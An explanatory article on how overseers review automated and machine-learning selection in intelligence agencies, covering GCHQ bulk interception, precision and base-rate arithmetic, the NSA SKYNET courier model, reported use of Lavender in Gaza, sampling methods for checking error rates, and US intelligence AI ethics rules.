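# Oversight of machine learning and automated selection in intelligence agencies

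## What do automated selection systems do, and who reviews them?

Intelligence agencies collect far more messages, call records and personal data than their staff can read, so they use software to decide which people, messages or records an analyst will see. This is called automated selection. For a long time the software mostly followed rules written by people, such as a list of telephone numbers to look for. Agencies now also use machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to example data. An agency can use a model to rank possible targets, filter bulk data or produce names that no investigator had.

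People under surveillance rarely find out, so they rarely complain, and democracies have set up overseers to check intelligence agencies on their behalf. An overseer is any body outside an agency's chain of command that authorises, inspects or reviews its work, such as a judge, commissioner, inspector or parliamentary committee. Much of the overseers' procedure assumes that an official asks for permission to watch someone, or types in a search, and can give a reason for it. Nobody writes down a reason for a model's ranking, and overseers are still working out what to ask about it instead.

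### From a cable to an analyst's screen

One of the fuller public descriptions of the process concerns bulk interception of communications by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, divided the process into three steps: choosing which communications links to access, selecting which communications to collect from them, and deciding which of those to examine.

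In 2015 the global internet was made up of about 100,000 fibre-optic links. GCHQ had access to a tiny fraction of them and picked the ones most likely to carry something useful. If an email between two foreign cities travels along one of those links, it first goes through a coarse filter that discards much of the least promising traffic. Software then searches the remaining traffic for selectors, which are identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, used to pick out communications.

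GCHQ has run two processes at this stage. In the "strong selector" process, software compares passing traffic with a list of selectors in near real time. In the "complex query" process, which covers far fewer links, the software looks for a combination of perhaps three or four criteria, some of them too weak to single anyone out on their own. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case that rights groups and others brought before the European Court of Human Rights, the UK government explained that the system immediately discarded messages that went only through the strong-selector process and matched nothing. It kept the complex-query material for a few days while the queries ran, then deleted whatever the agency had not selected for examination.

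Even after all this, too much remains to read. In the mid-2010s, GCHQ's analysts used experience and judgement to choose among the results, and they never looked at the vast majority of what the agency had collected. A machine learning model can do part of that sorting. It scores each message or person by how closely it resembles the examples of interest in the model's training data. The agency sets a threshold, and the software passes on only the results that score above it. The analyst gets a list with the highest scores at the top, reads some entries and decides whether any deserve a closer look. It is not public how much of GCHQ's sorting now works this way.

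The analyst's decision may end in a line of an intelligence report, and may also lead to more surveillance. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, a study for the UK's Alan Turing Institute, point out that agencies can analyse data to find further sources, which they then target for collection. If the sender's address goes onto the selector list, the system will keep the next email automatically.

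### Fixed rules and learned models

A rule such as "Keep every call to this number" is fixed, so it gives the same result for the same call until somebody edits it. A reviewer can read the rule, ask why the number is on the list and check whether a particular call matched.

A learned model starts from training data, the examples to which its developers fit it. Suppose an agency wants to find people who buy parts for a foreign missile programme, and that it holds records on 200 confirmed buyers and 50,000 ordinary traders. The developers describe each person by a set of measurable features: how often they ship to certain ports, how many companies they have registered, whom they email. A training program gives each feature a starting weight, scores the examples, compares the scores with the known answers and nudges the weights so that the errors shrink. It repeats this many times. In a simple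 case the finished model is a weighted sum,

score = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are one person's features, the w's are the weights that came out of training, and f squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1. Large neural networks stack many layers of such sums and can have billions of weights. No official chose those weights, and few of them correspond to anything an investigator would recognise as a reason.

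A score of 0.9 may mean only that a person resembles the known buyers more than someone with a score of 0.8 does, not that nine in ten people with that score are buyers. To find out how reliable the scores are, the developers have to test the model on cases they kept out of training.

The threshold determines which scores lead the software to pass a person on. A low threshold catches more of the real buyers, but also more freight agents who merely ship to the same ports. A freight agent on the list is a false positive, a person wrongly flagged. A real buyer left off it is a false negative. For a given model, moving the threshold generally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Janjeva and colleagues quote earlier research which found that intelligence analysts consider false negatives the most serious errors, and are likely to tolerate more false positives when time is short or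 the stakes are high. They add that a false positive may matter more to the person whose privacy is at issue, and that too many false positives draw investigators away from the real culprits. Setting the threshold is therefore a decision about who is harmed by mistakes, even if it is recorded only as a number in a settings file.

### What agencies use them for

When an agency ranks targets, it already has a list of people or phone numbers and wants to decide where to focus. The people on the list have usually attracted suspicion in some other way, and a bad ranking mostly leads the agency to focus on the wrong people among them.

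A system that filters bulk data takes in a stream of messages and deletes most of them. False negatives are hard to discover afterwards because the wrongly rejected messages have been deleted.

Lead generation reaches furthest, because an agency runs a model over a large dataset to find people it had never heard of. GCHQ has called this "target discovery". The data may be a bulk personal dataset, which is a large set of personal data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A false positive draws the agency's attention to someone it had no other reason to notice. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), Britain's main overseer of surveillance, named two principal interests in AI: whether it increases the number of people whom authorities can investigate, and how it changes the intrusion on privacy, including the privacy of people who are not the target (IPCO, 2025).

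The same software can serve all of these purposes, but a reviewer's approval of it for one use is weak evidence that it will work for another. A model that sorts a few hundred existing suspects well may do badly when an agency runs it over a whole population, where true cases are rare.

Intelligence agencies have also begun to use language models, which process and generate text. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, said in its 2025–2026 annual report that it is developing a tool to translate material from more than 200 languages, extract relevant information from large datasets and answer analysts' questions in a chat. The tool also searches by meaning as well as by keyword, and groups data by topic. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft and edit, assist with triage and flag trends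 for people to examine further. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

These tools select material, even though they may look like office aids. A search by meaning returns some documents and leaves others out, and a summary drops most of what went into it. If a summary of 400 intercepted messages omits the one important sentence, the analyst has a false negative and no sign of it. IPCO's definition of AI is wide enough to cover such tools. The criteria in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) include systems that generate text or predictions, and IPCO's interest extends to AI features inside commonly used software.

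### Who looks, and at which step

Authorising judges and commissioners review requests before collection begins. In Britain, a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner. IPCO reports that in 2024 the commissioners considered 27 warrants for bulk interception, 24 for bulk communications data (the who, when and where of messages, without their content) and 29 for bulk equipment interference (large-scale hacking), and approved all 80. Approval is not automatic. Across all the powers, the commissioners asked for outside clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applications passed only after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. Still, the 80 bulk approvals are a small number of decisions for a very large amount of data.

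Canada has a comparable office, the Intelligence Commissioner. According to the office's *2025 Annual Report*, the commissioner must be a retired superior-court judge, works part-time, and approves or rejects certain activities that the country's two main intelligence agencies plan.

Reviewers see a warrant application. Under the UK government's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice*, a single warrant authorises both obtaining the data and selecting it for examination, so the commissioner approves the selection before any software has scored a record.

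Inspectorates carry out their reviews afterwards and focus mainly on analysts' decisions to look at something. They read the agency's logs, question staff and check samples. According to IPCO's *Inspections*, one of its three inspection teams covers the intelligence agencies, the Ministry of Defence and other bodies that intercept communications. During 2024, members of IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, joined inspections at MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ.

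An inspector general is a permanent investigator for one or more agencies who can follow a problem or complaint through any of the steps. American inspectors general work inside the agencies but also report to Congress. New Zealand's inspector general has a separate office, and its background paper *Global AI frameworks and regulation* discusses what makes AI difficult to oversee.

Parliamentary committees review the agencies in less detail. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee covers their policies, spending, administration and operations, so it could ask why GCHQ bought a model and what it cost, but it is in no position to go through search logs. The committee has access to secrets, but it complained in its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) that gaps in its remit and acute problems with staffing and governance in its office had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

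Courts are usually the last to review these systems, when someone brings a case, and they tend to judge the legal regime as a whole. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that the intrusion on privacy grows as bulk interception moves through its stages, and that a country therefore needs "end-to-end safeguards". It faulted the British system of the time because no independent body authorised the warrants, the applications did not list the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to an individual without prior internal authorisation. The reasoning about growing intrusion seems to apply equally to scoring, but scoring has no obvious equivalent of a "category of selector" that an agency could list in an application.

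### What a reviewer can examine

The legal paperwork is the easiest evidence for a reviewer to get. It includes the warrant, the stated purpose and the argument for proportionality (the legal test of whether the purpose justifies the intrusion). A reviewer can tell from it whether the agency had authority to act, but not whether the model does what the paperwork describes.

A reviewer can also examine who was flagged, what scores they received, and what the analysts did next. Checking a sample of flagged people against what investigators later learned gives some idea of the false positives. To find false negatives, which are not on the list, the reviewer also has to sample people who scored below the threshold, and that means looking into the affairs of people the system did not flag.

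A reviewer with access can also examine the model itself, including its code, weights, version history and threshold, and run test cases to see what changes the score. This takes technical skill, and overseers differ in how much access they have.

The remaining object is the training data. It raises questions that the other three do not, about whose records the developers used, under what authority the agency had collected them, and who decided which examples counted as true cases. If the 200 confirmed missile-parts buyers all came from investigations into one country's diaspora, the model will tend to select more people like them. Sometimes the agency itself cannot answer these questions. Janjeva and colleagues note that an agency may use a model that a third party has already trained, in which case neither the agency nor its overseer may be able to examine the training examples.

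### Why warrants and search logs fit a model badly

British review developed around individual acts. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that whenever analysts added a new selector, they had to complete a written record of why it was necessary and proportionate, starting from a drop-down menu. IPCO's report for 2017 said that before examining bulk communications data, a GCHQ analyst recorded the authorised purpose, a reference number tying the search to a specific intelligence requirement, and a justification of its necessity and proportionality. Inspectors then audited a number of these requests. This method works because each act has an author, a reason and, usually, a subject.

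When an agency runs the missile-parts model on a dataset of two million people, that single run affects all of them, though nearly all fall below the threshold and no human sees their names. Suppose an analyst then opens the seventh name on the list and writes that the search is necessary because the person scored highly. An inspector can confirm from this entry that the analyst followed the procedure, but can't learn from it or any other document why this person ranked seventh, because nobody decided it. The rank resulted from the model's weights, the training examples, and the scores of everyone else in the dataset. If a real buyer scored just under the threshold, the inspector has no entry to audit for that person.

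An inspector can read a query with four criteria and ask whether they make sense together, but reading a model's million weights would not help the inspector assess its selections. Review of bulk interception was arguably never fully individual, however. The UK government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that judges could not approve each selector in advance, because GCHQ used many thousands of them and sometimes had to change them quickly. Complex queries were also already less specific than naming a suspect.

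A more basic objection is that people lose very little when nobody looks at them. England's Court of Appeal took roughly this view in *Bridges*, a 2020 case about police facial recognition. It held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible, and that a slight effect does not become weightier because other people share it. Janjeva and colleagues present the counterargument that scanning puts whole groups under surveillance, so intrusions that are trivial individually may be disproportionate in total. They regard the question as open, and their 14 interviewees and focus-group participants did not settle it. One government lawyer thought it important that a machine could sort data without a person seeing the contents at first, while others were less sure that this made much difference. British law is not consistent on this point. It gives bulk personal datasets special treatment because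 most of the people in them are of no interest, which is a concern about the whole population in the data rather than any one person.

If that concern is sound, reviewers should examine the model throughout the time an agency builds and uses it, with individual searches as one source of evidence among several. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has moved in this direction with its *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions covering a model from its first concept to the use of its results. The framework is an aid, not IPCO policy or the legal test.

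## How often do the models err, and can a reviewer tell?

A reviewer can measure how often a model is wrong in several valid ways. Janjeva and colleagues define accuracy as the "degree of correctness of the data or prediction", which leaves open which predictions to count. When a model searches a whole population for a handful of people, one way of counting can give an accuracy of 99.9% and another less than 1% for the same model on the same data.

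### Rare targets and false flags

Everyone a model scores ends up in one of four groups. Besides the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), there are true positives (TP), who are targets whom the model flags, and true negatives (TN), who are people it rightly leaves alone. The usual measures come from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

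false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, and recall is the share of targets whom the model flags. The base rate is the share of targets in the whole population. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets whom the model flags. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision, but the two can differ greatly.

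Suppose an agency runs a model on the records of 10 million people, 100 of whom are true targets. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model flags 90 of the targets and about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are true targets, is therefore 90 / 10,090, which is about 0.9%, or 1 in 112.

The developers could still truthfully call this model 99.9% accurate, because it gives the right answer for all but about 10,010 of the 10 million. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 99.999%.

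If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, precision is low unless f is tiny as well. To reach even 50% precision in the example without losing recall, the model could wrongly flag only about one non-target in 111,000. Now suppose the agency uses the model on 1,000 existing suspects, 100 of whom are targets. With the same recall and false positive rate it makes 90 correct flags and about one wrong one, so precision is 99%. (In practice the false positive rate would probably be worse, since innocent people who have already attracted suspicion tend to look more like targets than the average person does.)

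Raising the threshold shortens the list and removes some targets from it. The rates in this table are invented, except in the row that repeats the example, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
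| Very high | 20% | 0.001% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

At the strictest setting, the list shrinks to 120 names. Most of those people are still not targets, and the agency misses 80 of its 100 targets.

A model with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because someone on its list is about 900 times as likely to be a target as someone picked at random. The model may be a reasonable way to narrow a search if the next step is to compare the list with records that the agency already lawfully holds, but plainly not if the next step is an arrest or an airstrike. A reviewer can't judge the figure without knowing what happens to the people on the list.

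### SKYNET: seven known couriers and 55 million phones

This arithmetic applied to the US National Security Agency's (NSA) attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from mobile phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 NSA slides about the attempt, dated June 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden. The analysts had "a handful of courier selectors" and looked for others that behaved similarly among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They compared phones on 80 features of movement and use, rather than following chains of calls from known suspects, and observed that couriers travelled more often than typical phone users.

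Their known cases were seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity. They held out each pair in turn, fitted a model to the others, and checked whether it could pick out the held-out pair among 100,000 random Pakistani selectors. They assumed that none of the random selectors belonged to a courier.

Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To get more training data, they searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has posted a copy of the slides in which the table of results is legible. The false alarm rates below are for each method when it missed half the known couriers, and the third column multiplies them by 55 million.

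| Method | False alarm rate | Implied false alarms among 55 million | Already under surveillance in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with added training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were, so nobody can work out the precision from them. If 100 of the 55 million phones had belonged to couriers, the best model would have found 50 of them and raised 4,400 false alarms, for a precision of about 1%. With 1,000 courier phones, the precision would have been about 10%.

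These rates are also less certain than they look, because they rest on few cases. A rate of 0.008% on 100,000 test selectors is eight selectors, and chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across the full population. The miss rate rests on seven pairs. If a model finds four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 18% to 90%. The added training data also slightly worsened one measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which rewards a model for putting a known courier near the very top of the list.

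When the analysts ran the best model on the whole population, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were "tasked", meaning that the agency was already collecting on them. A random 500 would be expected to include 0.64. The analysts took the result as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it is evidence that the model had found some real pattern. But a tasked selector does not necessarily belong to a courier. If the chance figure refers to the same population, roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors were tasked. The result therefore measures agreement with a very broad list of the agency's existing interests, and the slides do not show who the other 479 were.

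One slide shows the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. An online archive of Snowden documents, in its entry on the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), describes the slide as labelling Zaidan a member of a terrorist group because of his travel. That may overstate the model's role, because the slide also carries a person number from TIDE, a US government database of suspected terrorists, and the label may have come from there. Wherever it came from, the label is only the agency's allegation, and a reporter who travels to meet sources could easily resemble a courier in phone records.

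Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup, in which the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the algorithm. A common flaw of this kind is to test a model on the same cases used to fit it. According to the slides, the analysts guarded against this by holding out each courier pair in turn. This does not help much with only seven couriers, though, especially if they knew each other or worked in similar ways. A model could recognise one of them from the other six and still fail on couriers from a different network.

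The article also suggested, more dramatically, that the program might have led to the deaths of innocent people. Drone strikes had killed an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, and the US government had classified most of them as extremists. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) made the milder claim that thousands of Pakistanis may have been mislabelled. The arithmetic makes mislabelling on that scale plausible if the agency ever used a threshold like the one in the test, but it does not support the claim about deaths. The slides do not link any score to a strike, and the analysts called their results preliminary.

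Little is known about how the NSA used SKYNET in practice. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a page about a second set of slides, describes automated analysis of bulk phone data followed by "analytic triage", so people apparently sorted the results before any further step. A courier model was one part of a larger set. The Intercept's copy of the second set of slides also lists phones that only receive calls, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and frequent switching off. Neither set of slides includes an operational threshold or any record of what happened to the people the software flagged.

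### Lavender and the 10% figure

In Gaza, Israel's army has reportedly used scores of this kind to help choose whom to bomb. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They also alleged that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thorough checks, even though the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote in Fortune that the officers described a score from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza, but that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

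According to the officers, as Ynet also recounted, the 10% figure comes from the intelligence unit's check of a random sample of Lavender's results. They said the unit concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use. Abraham put the sample at several hundred. If that is right, the 90% figure is an estimate of precision, meaning the unit judged about nine in ten flagged people to be militants, and it does not measure recall.

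Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, published an analysis that likewise refers to thousands of civilians who may have been misidentified. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000, assuming the threshold had not changed since the unit drew the sample. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites reports that officers set the threshold themselves. If they lowered it after the check to get more targets, the 90% no longer applied.

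A comparison with SKYNET, though it rests on alleged figures, shows that a reviewer cannot judge how many flags are correct from the false positive rate alone. About two million people live in Gaza, so 3,700 wrong flags would be a false positive rate of nearly 0.2%, about the same as the 0.18% in SKYNET's first random-forest test. In Pakistan, that rate would have produced 99,000 false alarms, far outnumbering any real couriers. In Gaza, 90% of the people flagged would be members of armed groups, because they make up a far larger share of the population than couriers do in Pakistan.

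In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, which Meyer quotes, Israel's army denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer account from the army (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The army denies that the database is a list of operatives it may attack, and says that inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. It says that an analyst has to make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The account gives no error rate.

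Some evidence seems to conflict with the April denial. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or relied on the same technology. The organization could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how much it relied on them alongside other intelligence.

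The film *NAZA* revived the dispute in September 2026. It draws on 24 Israeli military or intelligence sources whose identities it protects (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). The army replied that AI had "never independently selected targets to strike" and that the interviewees usually knew only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, 2026).

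Much of the army's reply concerns what its binding directives allow, whereas the officers described what they say they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be true if practice departed from the rules, but outsiders cannot check. Sylvia (2025), in a yearbook article on Israel's military AI, points out that the army has not permitted access to its systems, so nobody outside can say exactly how they work.

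### Why the true error rate is so hard to find

A company that filters spam can measure its errors because users keep telling it which messages were spam. Intelligence agencies get few such corrections, and the ones they get are unrepresentative.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the system's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed members of armed groups and many people whose status is unknown, and the model scores everyone by their likeness to the confirmed members. Testers of such models usually treat the unlabelled people as non-targets, as the NSA did. This has little effect on the results when targets are extremely rare. If there were 100 courier phones among 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.18 courier phones on average.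 But the Israeli army puts Hamas's strength at tens of thousands, so a random sample of 100,000 people from Gaza could well include more than a thousand members. If the model flagged them, the test would count them all as false alarms.

The agency also decides who counts as a confirmed case. The NSA's analysts chose their extra couriers partly for their "interesting" travel, then fitted a model that looked for interesting travel, so some of the improvement could be circular. Lavender's training data reportedly included some Palestinian civil defence (rescue) workers, and Human Rights Watch warned that a broad official definition of a terrorist organisation would carry through to the results. If the unit that supplied the labels also judged the sample, the 90% figure may partly measure how well the model had learned the unit's assumptions.

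The agency follows up mainly on the people the model flagged. If investigators confirm 50 targets among them, all 50 will have scored above the threshold, and recall on that set will look perfect. When developers add those cases to the training data, the next version gets better at finding the same kind of person, but targets who behave differently never enter the data.

An error rate also goes out of date. The relation between behaviour and guilt changes, which statisticians call drift, and a model fitted to last year's patterns can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who later headed Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the signs of suspicion mentioned in the book include repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to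 leave their homes, and after that a change of address meant very little. Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used this sign, but any model that relied on movement and phone use would have faced the same problem. Errors in linking a phone to a person would also have grown. One officer, in a passage of Abraham's investigation that Common Dreams quoted, alleged that most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had given their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

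The remedy is to measure again at intervals, and whenever conditions change. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The army says it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. Updating and verifying the data is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the scores still pick out the right people.

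Finally, an average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flags 10,000 of 10 million people, or 0.1%. If 500,000 of those 10 million people belong to a minority with strong family ties to the region the agency is watching, and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, they account for 5,000 of the false flags. The other 9.5 million people account for the remaining 5,000, a rate of about 0.05%. An innocent member of the minority is therefore 19 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person outside it. Occupational groups are worth checking as well as ethnic and religious ones, because journalists, aid workers and freight agents can all have unusual patterns of contact and travel for ordinary reasons.

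### What a sample can settle

A reviewer can get a decent estimate of precision without seeing inside the model. The reviewer draws flagged people at random, investigates each one properly, and counts how many really were targets. For a sample of n people with an observed precision of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 360 out of 400 sampled people turn out to be targets, precision is 90%, give or take three percentage points. The length of the list hardly matters, so 400 checks give nearly the same margin of error for a million names as for 10,000. If only four of the 400 are targets, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to refute a claim that most of the list was right. The reviewer should also draw a separate sample from any group for which the list might be less accurate, since 400 people drawn from the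 whole list may include only a few members of that group.

This works only if the reviewer can find out who really was a target. If the only evidence is the intelligence that the model used, the check is nearly circular, and the reviewer will have to record some people as "unknown". The reviewer should count these people separately and show how precision would change if all of them were innocent.

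Missed targets are much harder to find. Suppose the reviewer samples 3,000 people whom the model did not flag and finds no targets among them. If a share p of the unflagged were targets, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged people are targets. Since nearly 10 million people are unflagged, there could still be as many as about 10,000 missed targets.

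In the worked example the model had missed only ten. The sample had about a 0.3% chance of including any of them, and would probably have included none if the model had missed 300. The reviewer would have to investigate about three million people, nearly all of them innocent, to lower the upper bound to ten, and no overseer could justify that intrusion even if it had the staff.

Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient, since missed targets should be more common there. If the reviewer checks 3,000 people chosen at random from the 20,000 with the next-highest scores and finds no targets, there are probably no more than about 20 among the 20,000. This leaves out the millions of people with lower scores, including any target who looks nothing like the training examples.

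To estimate recall, a reviewer has to start from known targets and count how many the model flags. The agency can set aside historical cases for this before training. If the model flags 45 out of 50, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. But all 50 are people the agency caught, often with the methods that also shaped the training data, and those it never caught may be harder for the model to find too. Testers can also plant invented records that imitate a target's behaviour. This tests the whole system, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to imitate.

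Perhaps the best evidence comes from targets who turn up later by an unrelated route, such as a tip from an informant or an arrest in another country, because the model did not help to find them. If 40 people are found that way, and the agency's old lists show that the model had flagged 30 of them, its recall for such people is about 75%. The agency needs to have kept the lists, and it may take years to accumulate 40 cases.

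### Do human checkers catch the mistakes?

Agencies usually answer concerns about error by pointing out that a person checks the results. How much this protects against error depends on whether that person judges independently or accepts the model's output. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output "automation bias". Human Rights Watch reports that studies, including some of military applications, have found that people using digital tools may scrutinise results less and may keep relying on them despite contradictory information. It adds that pressure to produce many targets quickly makes this worse.

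The most detailed description of such deference in intelligence work is still an allegation. One of Abraham's officers claimed to have spent about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officer, whom Common Dreams also quoted, described having "zero added value as a human" beyond approving what the system had chosen. This check can catch an error only when the person wrongly flagged is a woman, so it can't distinguish a militant from a neighbour or brother who now carries the militant's phone.

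Israel's army describes a very different process, in which analysts independently examine the basis of a suggestion before an authorised officer approves it. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the army said that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It could support that claim by publishing how often analysts rejected a suggestion and how often they were right to. The army's published account includes no such figures, and other countries' intelligence agencies seem to have published few, if any.

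As a rough first check on whether flags were reviewed thoroughly, a reviewer can estimate how long the work would take. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which a small team could finish in a week. In the worked example, spending two hours on each of the 10,090 flagged people would take around 12 working years. An agency that reports a thorough review of every flag should be able to show that it had enough staff to do it. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, includes the question of whether results come too fast or in too great a volume for humans to inspect.

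A reviewer can learn more from rejection rates with an estimate of the model's precision. Suppose sampling puts precision at 90%, so about 100 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. If analysts reject only ten in 1,000, at least 90 wrong flags are getting through. Without the estimate, the reviewer could mistake the low rejection rate for evidence of a good model. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because an analyst who has dismissed 111 false flags in a row may well dismiss the 112th even though it is real.

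In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a +972 Magazine article fiercely critical of the war, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when people approve targets in seconds, we learn very little from their sign-off about who is being killed. The factual claims about Gaza are still disputed, but the argument applies to any agency that offers a signature as evidence of checking.

A reviewer can test the analysts who check the model's flags more directly by mixing cases with known answers into their queue, under safeguards that stop anyone from acting on them. If the queue includes 100 flagged people whom the agency knows to be innocent and the analysts approve 70 of those flags, they are catching 30% of such errors. The reviewer can also have some analysts judge a case before they see the model's score, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw the score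 first. If the second group approves many more of the wrong flags, the score is swaying them.

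## What rules govern machine learning in US intelligence agencies?

A reviewer can run these tests only if the agency has kept the right data and must hand it over. US rules on what agencies must test and record come from a statute, a directive from the director of national intelligence, a presidential memorandum that replaced an earlier one, and the agencies' own ethical guidance. Most of the duties apply to the 18 agencies in the US intelligence community and to the director, who coordinates them. Very few of these rules give an outside body any right of access.

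### The 2020 Principles and Framework

The oldest of these documents date from 2020. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* lists six commitments, including to obey the law, to look for and reduce bias, and to apply human judgement, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. A closing note describes the Principles as "general norms" that do not change existing law or policy, so an agency that ignored them would break a rule only if it also violated some other one.

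The longer companion document, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists mainly of questions for the people who buy, build or use a model. They are grouped under ten headings, from the model's purpose and legal basis to its testing and periodic review. Many of the questions are good. Some are about performance, including which measures suit the task, "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", what false positives would mean for the people under analysis, and how much drift from the original performance is acceptable. Others are about human oversight, including whether adding a human checker could introduce a bias of its own, and whether the person who receives a complaint about the model has the authority to stop its use.

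The agency doesn't have to answer the Framework's questions about the missile-parts model, though honest written answers would save an inspector weeks of work. The Framework calls itself a "living document" and "not a checklist", and warns that parts of it may not apply in every case. It also sets no minimum standard, so an agency that accepts a precision of 1% has answered as fully as one that requires 90%. Documentation, which comes up under most of the headings, is the main way to check whether developers used the Framework at all. The Framework lists auditors and overseers among the people who might need to understand a model, but it gives neither group a right to the records.

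The Framework now has a new name. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order covers websites and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged (*'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, Free Press Journal, 2026). The U.S. Intelligence Community's index page now lists a "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework". An older version of the page lists the same four documents under their previous titles, including interim guidance on general-purpose models, so only the titles seem to have changed.

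### What Congress has required

Congress passed its main law on AI in the intelligence agencies in December 2022 and expanded it a year later. The law (50 U.S.C. § 3334m) makes the director of national intelligence responsible for AI policy across the agencies and requires the director's policies to be consistent with the 2020 Principles and Framework or their successors. This gives the voluntary guidance some legal weight, but only over the director's policies, so an analyst who ignored it would not breach the statute.

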